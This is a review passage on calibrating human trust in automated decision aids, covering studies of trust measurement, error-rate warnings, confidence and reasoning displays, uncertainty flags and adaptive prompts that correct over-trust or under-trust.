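If trust differs so much between people and changes so quickly, a system that tries to correct it would need to measure it continuously. Rindfuss and colleagues tested whether bodily signals and behaviour could replace repeated questions. Their 12 participants worked with satellite-classification aids that were right 67% or 84% of the time. The team calculated 680 possible predictors of trust from six kinds of sensor, questionnaires about the participants, and behaviour such as how often they reviewed or disagreed with the aid's labels.

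They built the model on five of the six trials in each session and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with ten random selections. On average, the model used 320 of the predictors and accounted for 64% of the variation in the unseen ratings. Its typical error was 13% of the slider's length.

These figures do not show how well the model predicted changes in trust. Some participants gave steadily high or low ratings, so much of a model's score can come from identifying the participant. The predictions generally rose and fell with the ratings, but they were less accurate for two people whose trust changed sharply. In one of the ten tests, the errors for these two were 15% and 21% of the scale, compared with 7% for the most predictable participant. Predictions also got worse when the model had no earlier data from the person, so an operator would probably have to supply trust ratings before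 the sensors could replace those ratings.

Even with perfect predictions, a system that tried to correct people's trust would also need to know how reliable the aid was.

### What a rating can show about calibration

Someone who gives 67 out of 100 to an aid that is right 67% of the time is not necessarily calibrated, because the statement they are rating, "I trust this autonomous system", is not about percentages. Two analysts may both correctly believe that an aid is right 80% of the time, but one rates their trust at 80 because they are on a training exercise, while the other rates it at 40 because they could send a patrol into an ambush.

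The bottom of the scale is equally unclear. An aid that is right 50% of the time is useless when there are only two possible answers, so a person could reasonably rate it 50, to match its reliability, or 0, to reflect its value.

People also use the slider differently. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (2025) describes ten people who watched a simulated robot arm place cubes on a rack. All saw roughly the same number of correct and incorrect placements. Eight used the whole scale at some point, but one of the other two never gave a rating above 0.6. The researchers analysed each person separately and do not claim that ratings from different people are comparable.

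Ratings are better at showing whether a person trusts a more reliable aid more than a less reliable one, and how long their trust takes to respond when an aid's reliability changes. They can also show whether past experience affects trust. If researchers randomly assign people to groups, and the groups report different levels of trust in equally reliable aids, at least one group's trust depends on something other than the aid's present reliability.

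Researchers can measure calibration in percentage points by asking people how often the aid will be right, as Strickland and colleagues did. People often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because they expect automation to be flawless and react strongly when it is not. These estimates are easy to interpret, but they cover only the operator's belief about reliability, which is one part of trust.

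Even a clear question about overall reliability may be too broad. The least reliable detector in Chung and Yang's experiment was right on 62 of 100 trials. Its "Danger" messages were right 8 times out of 44 (18%), and its "Clear" messages 54 times out of 56 (96%). An operator who rated it 18 after "Danger" and 96 after "Clear" would be judging both messages accurately, although neither rating is close to 62.

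## Which information helps operators trust the right suggestions

Designers can tell operators about an aid's errors beforehand, add information to each suggestion, or prompt operators who seem to trust the aid too much or too little. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a paper on advice from language models, notes that such measures have had some success but do not always work. A measure works if operators accept more right suggestions or reject more wrong ones, and the gain in one is larger than any loss in the other. Higher trust alone is not enough, because a measure such as adding a rationale may raise trust in wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

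### Telling operators which errors to expect

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to look for mines in sonar images. An automated target recognition system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine and was right on 83% of images. In one block of 100 images, half of them with mines, it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. In another, it gave 6 false alarms and missed 11. Before each block, the researchers told half the participants whether the false-alarm rate was high or low. Nobody received feedback during these blocks.

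The informed group trusted the aid more (p = 0.04) but was not reliably better at telling images with mines from those without. Across both groups, participants were right on 81% of images in the block with few false alarms and 82% in the block with many, compared with 84% in an earlier block without the aid. The information therefore raised trust in an aid that was not improving their accuracy.

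The information did affect how participants relied on the aid. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more alarms, although mines were no more common. Informed participants' willingness hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues suggest that informed participants treated the alarms more cautiously when false alarms were frequent. That would have been sensible, because 79% of the alarms were correct in that block, compared with 87% in the other.

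Participants may have found the information hard to use. The script gave the false-alarm rates as 24% and 12% of trials, but these were percentages of the images without mines, so it led participants to expect twice as many false alarms as they would see. Participants also had to work out for themselves how much to trust an alarm. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell operators the probability that a mine is present when the aid reports one.

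A simple error rate may be easier to act on. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose a fictitious disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in tissue samples. A simulated AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on the 10 that had 40% dark cells. Students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong advice. Those who read that 80% were correct followed 20%, and those who read neither figure followed 29%. All three groups did about equally well when the advice was right.

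Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. The students who read "20% wrong" did differ reliably from those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted trials.

A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had mixed results. In a second experiment, with 198 people, it reduced the share of wrong advice that participants followed from about 30% to 17%. In a third, with 243 people, warned participants followed 32% of the wrong advice and unwarned participants 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who classified the same samples without AI got 4% wrong, so most of the harm remained despite the warning.

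### An instruction to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study from Paderborn University, tested the effect of telling people to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Its 131 participants classified images alone in one session and with simulated AI advice in another. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules they had to infer from examples. The others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to about 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks of 24, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

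The instruction made almost no difference to what participants accepted. The sceptical group accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions and 85% of the right ones, while the comparison group accepted 46% and 86%. Measured against their own performance without advice, sceptical participants gained slightly less from right suggestions than the comparison group did and were not reliably better protected against wrong ones. The researchers ran each task in a laboratory and online, and only the laboratory version of the shapes task suggested a benefit.

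Participants rated their trust and distrust five times. The first drop in the advice's accuracy, to 75%, had no clear effect on either rating, but trust fell and distrust rose after the advice became much worse. Neither rating returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. Performance did recover, and participants reported using the advice as much as they had at the start, so they seem to have relied on the aid again despite trusting it less.

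The researchers measured distrust separately because a person might trust an aid enough to use it while distrusting it enough to check its answers. But in this experiment, people who reported more trust generally reported less distrust. Trust and distrust were each rated with a single question, so some people may have answered one by reversing their answer to the other.

The instruction may have failed partly because participants could not tell which suggestions to reject. Their average performance without advice corresponds to roughly 68% correct answers, if they favoured neither answer. In Vicente and Matute's task, people could find nearly all the errors by looking at the sample, but the general warning still did not work reliably, so being able to check suggestions is not enough to make people check them.

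The two sets of instructions were also similar. Both groups read that the AI was very good but could make errors, and they read this only before the task. The researchers mention a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout did reduce over-reliance.

### Showing the aid's reasoning or its confidence

Information about a particular suggestion gives operators something more specific to check. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on conditions such as rain and on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and ease of detection. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students received feedback after each mission.

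In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, the conditions it had accounted for and the scores it had calculated. If the aid had not accounted for the rain, its graph had no rain symbol. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they knew meant 90% and 60% respectively.

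| Display | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 85% | 72% |
| Weights and reasoning | 91% | 73% |
| Weights and confidence | 87% | 72% |
| Weights, reasoning and confidence | 91% | 73% |

Students accepted more of the aid's right suggestions when it showed its reasoning. Given the aid's reliability, this raised the share of correct choices by roughly three to five percentage points. Students also decided faster and reported more trust. But they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did without the reasoning, even though the display now contained the evidence against them. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that people may not examine such information closely enough to find errors.

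Students used the aid's confidence information, but it had no overall effect on accuracy or trust. They rejected 74% of wrong suggestions labelled "somewhat confident", compared with 64% of those labelled "highly confident". They also accepted fewer right suggestions when the label was "somewhat confident", 87% compared with 91%. Tatasciore and colleagues explain the lack of an overall effect by noting that the two labels appeared equally often, so students' greater caution with "somewhat confident" suggestions roughly balanced their greater readiness to accept "highly confident" ones.

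The 60% label was also a poor reason to reject a suggestion, because with only two vehicles to choose from, a suggestion that is right 60% of the time is still more likely to be correct than the alternative. Students made no better use of the aid's reasoning with the label than without it, although the label could have helped by prompting them to study that reasoning more carefully.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots were usually right to reject it, but some rejected all of it, including the correct advice. Graded warnings have also helped people who had a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to check may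 depend more on a confidence signal.

### Classifiers that flag uncertain cases

An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of the categories it was trained on. If it was trained only on cats and dogs, it will label a squirrel as one or the other, often with high confidence. Researchers have built calibrated classifiers that report low confidence on unfamiliar images and likely errors, so that a person can check those cases.

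In *Are you sure about that?* (*Applied Ergonomics*, 2025), Capiola, Harris and colleagues gave the same participants classifiers that differed in accuracy and confidence. In most comparisons, people trusted the confident but inaccurate classifiers less, performed worse with them and took longer to decide. The lower trust was justified, but someone who knows that a confident classifier makes many mistakes still has to check all its labels to find them.

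In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) examined whether it matters which errors a classifier flags. They showed 130 people five grids of 15 labelled animal pictures and gave them 18 seconds per grid to correct the mistakes. A green border meant the classifier was at least 80% confident, and a yellow border meant it was less confident. Each grid had five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, which the classifier was supposed to recognise, while the other saw errors on animals it had never learned, such as squirrels.

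| Measure | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| How well people felt they understood the classifier, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

People felt they understood the classifier better when it failed on unfamiliar animals, and they corrected its errors half a second faster, but they corrected fewer of them. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants became complacent because the flags made sense to them, or that they gave up some accuracy for speed. They warn that the difference in accuracy was small and may be due to chance. The two groups did not differ reliably in how well they thought the classifier performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

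All participants saw flags, so the experiment cannot show how much the flags helped. Harris and colleagues report that in earlier work, people performed better and decided faster with calibrated classifiers than with ordinary ones.

The flags here were also perfect, in that every yellow label was wrong and every green one was right, so participants could have checked only the yellow ones. Some did, but others didn't trust the classifier and checked every picture, which lost them much of the time it could have saved. If the flags had been less reliable, those extra checks might have found errors that the flags missed.

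### Adaptive trust calibration

Operators may ignore information that is always on the screen. Adaptive trust calibration instead prompts them when their behaviour suggests that they trust the aid too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a rule that compares the probability that the operator would do a task correctly, P(operator), with the probability that the aid would, P(aid):

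over-trust: the operator relies on the aid although P(operator) > P(aid)

under-trust: the operator works alone although P(aid) > P(operator)

The rule assumes that people who rely on an aid expect it to do better than they would, and that people who work alone expect to do better than the aid, so it does not require a trust rating.

Okamura and Yamada tested the rule for over-trust in a simulation where a drone inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept an automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% in a storm, while participants' own accuracy stayed above 80%. The screen always showed the current reliability of the automatic inspection. During the storm, some participants also received a cue if they chose automatic inspection and had done so at least once at the previous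 two checkpoints.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, participants mostly kept using the automatic inspection, although they could hear the storm and see the lower reliability figure. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. People who received it were also reliably better than the group without cues at telling roads with potholes from roads without them, but the differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance.

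The accuracy figures are still close to what the change in behaviour should produce. If people are right 86% of the time by hand and the automation is right 50% of the time, doing 22% of inspections by hand gives 58% correct results, and doing 63% by hand gives 73%. A larger experiment might therefore have found a clear improvement. The comparison between groups is also less certain because only 116 of the 194 people who began the task completed enough inspections for the analysis.

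Okamura and Yamada did not ask participants how much they trusted the drone. The written message came close to telling participants what to do, so they may have followed it without changing their opinion of the automation. The rule helps people decide when to use the aid, but it does not identify which suggestions are wrong. It also works only if the designer can estimate both probabilities.

The rule can also flag a reasonable choice as over-trust. People may use a slightly less accurate aid because it saves time or lets them do something else. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P(operator) by a factor below 1 in such cases. If the operator would be right 80% of the time and the aid 70%, the original rule would warn an operator who used the aid. With a factor of 0.8, the operator's figure falls to 64% and no warning appears.

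### Adapting explanations to reported trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) later measured trust directly and covered both errors of calibration. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Both groups did a judge-advisor task in which the AI gave advice and stated its confidence. After learning the correct answer, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

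When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their mistakes were closely related to how much they trusted it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In some groups, participants whose last trust rating was 4 or lower saw an argument for the AI's next answer. In others, participants whose last rating was 9 or 10 saw reasons why that answer might be wrong. Other participants saw no extra text, and still others saw it on every question.

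When trust was low, people who saw arguments for the AI's answer rejected 13–31% fewer right suggestions, depending on the task and on how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 10–23% when trust was high. Neither kind of text caused an equal increase in the opposite mistake, and final answers became more accurate. Showing the text on every question worked less well, and showing arguments for every answer made doctors less accurate.

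Srinivasan and Thomason compared groups at moments when trust was low or high, which weakens the comparisons because an explanation can affect a person's later trust and so change who is included. When they counted all disagreements, most results were in the same direction, but they did not test those results for statistical significance.

Part of the benefit may have come from extra time to think, because participants who saw an argument for the AI's answer had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message before the advice saying that the AI was thinking did not help.

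The method depends on people reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from participants' behaviour instead, but could not accurately predict when trust was low or high. This is a problem for a system meant to work without interrupting people.

*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that would compare estimates of trust and trustworthiness while a person uses an AI system:

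gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

The system warns the person and prompts the language model if estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness differ by more than a chosen threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.10, estimated trust of 0.85 and estimated trustworthiness of 0.70 count as over-trust because the gap is 0.15. A lower threshold suits riskier work but would produce more warnings when the estimates are slightly wrong.

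Another approach is to use the details of each case to estimate whether operators should trust the aid. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique, 2025) does this with an algorithm that learns from past results which choice works best in each kind of situation. On three datasets, this raised the reward, a score for decision quality, by 10–38%. Showing operators this estimate could help them distinguish between individual suggestions, which a warning about their overall trust cannot do. However, the algorithm is itself a decision aid and can also be wrong.
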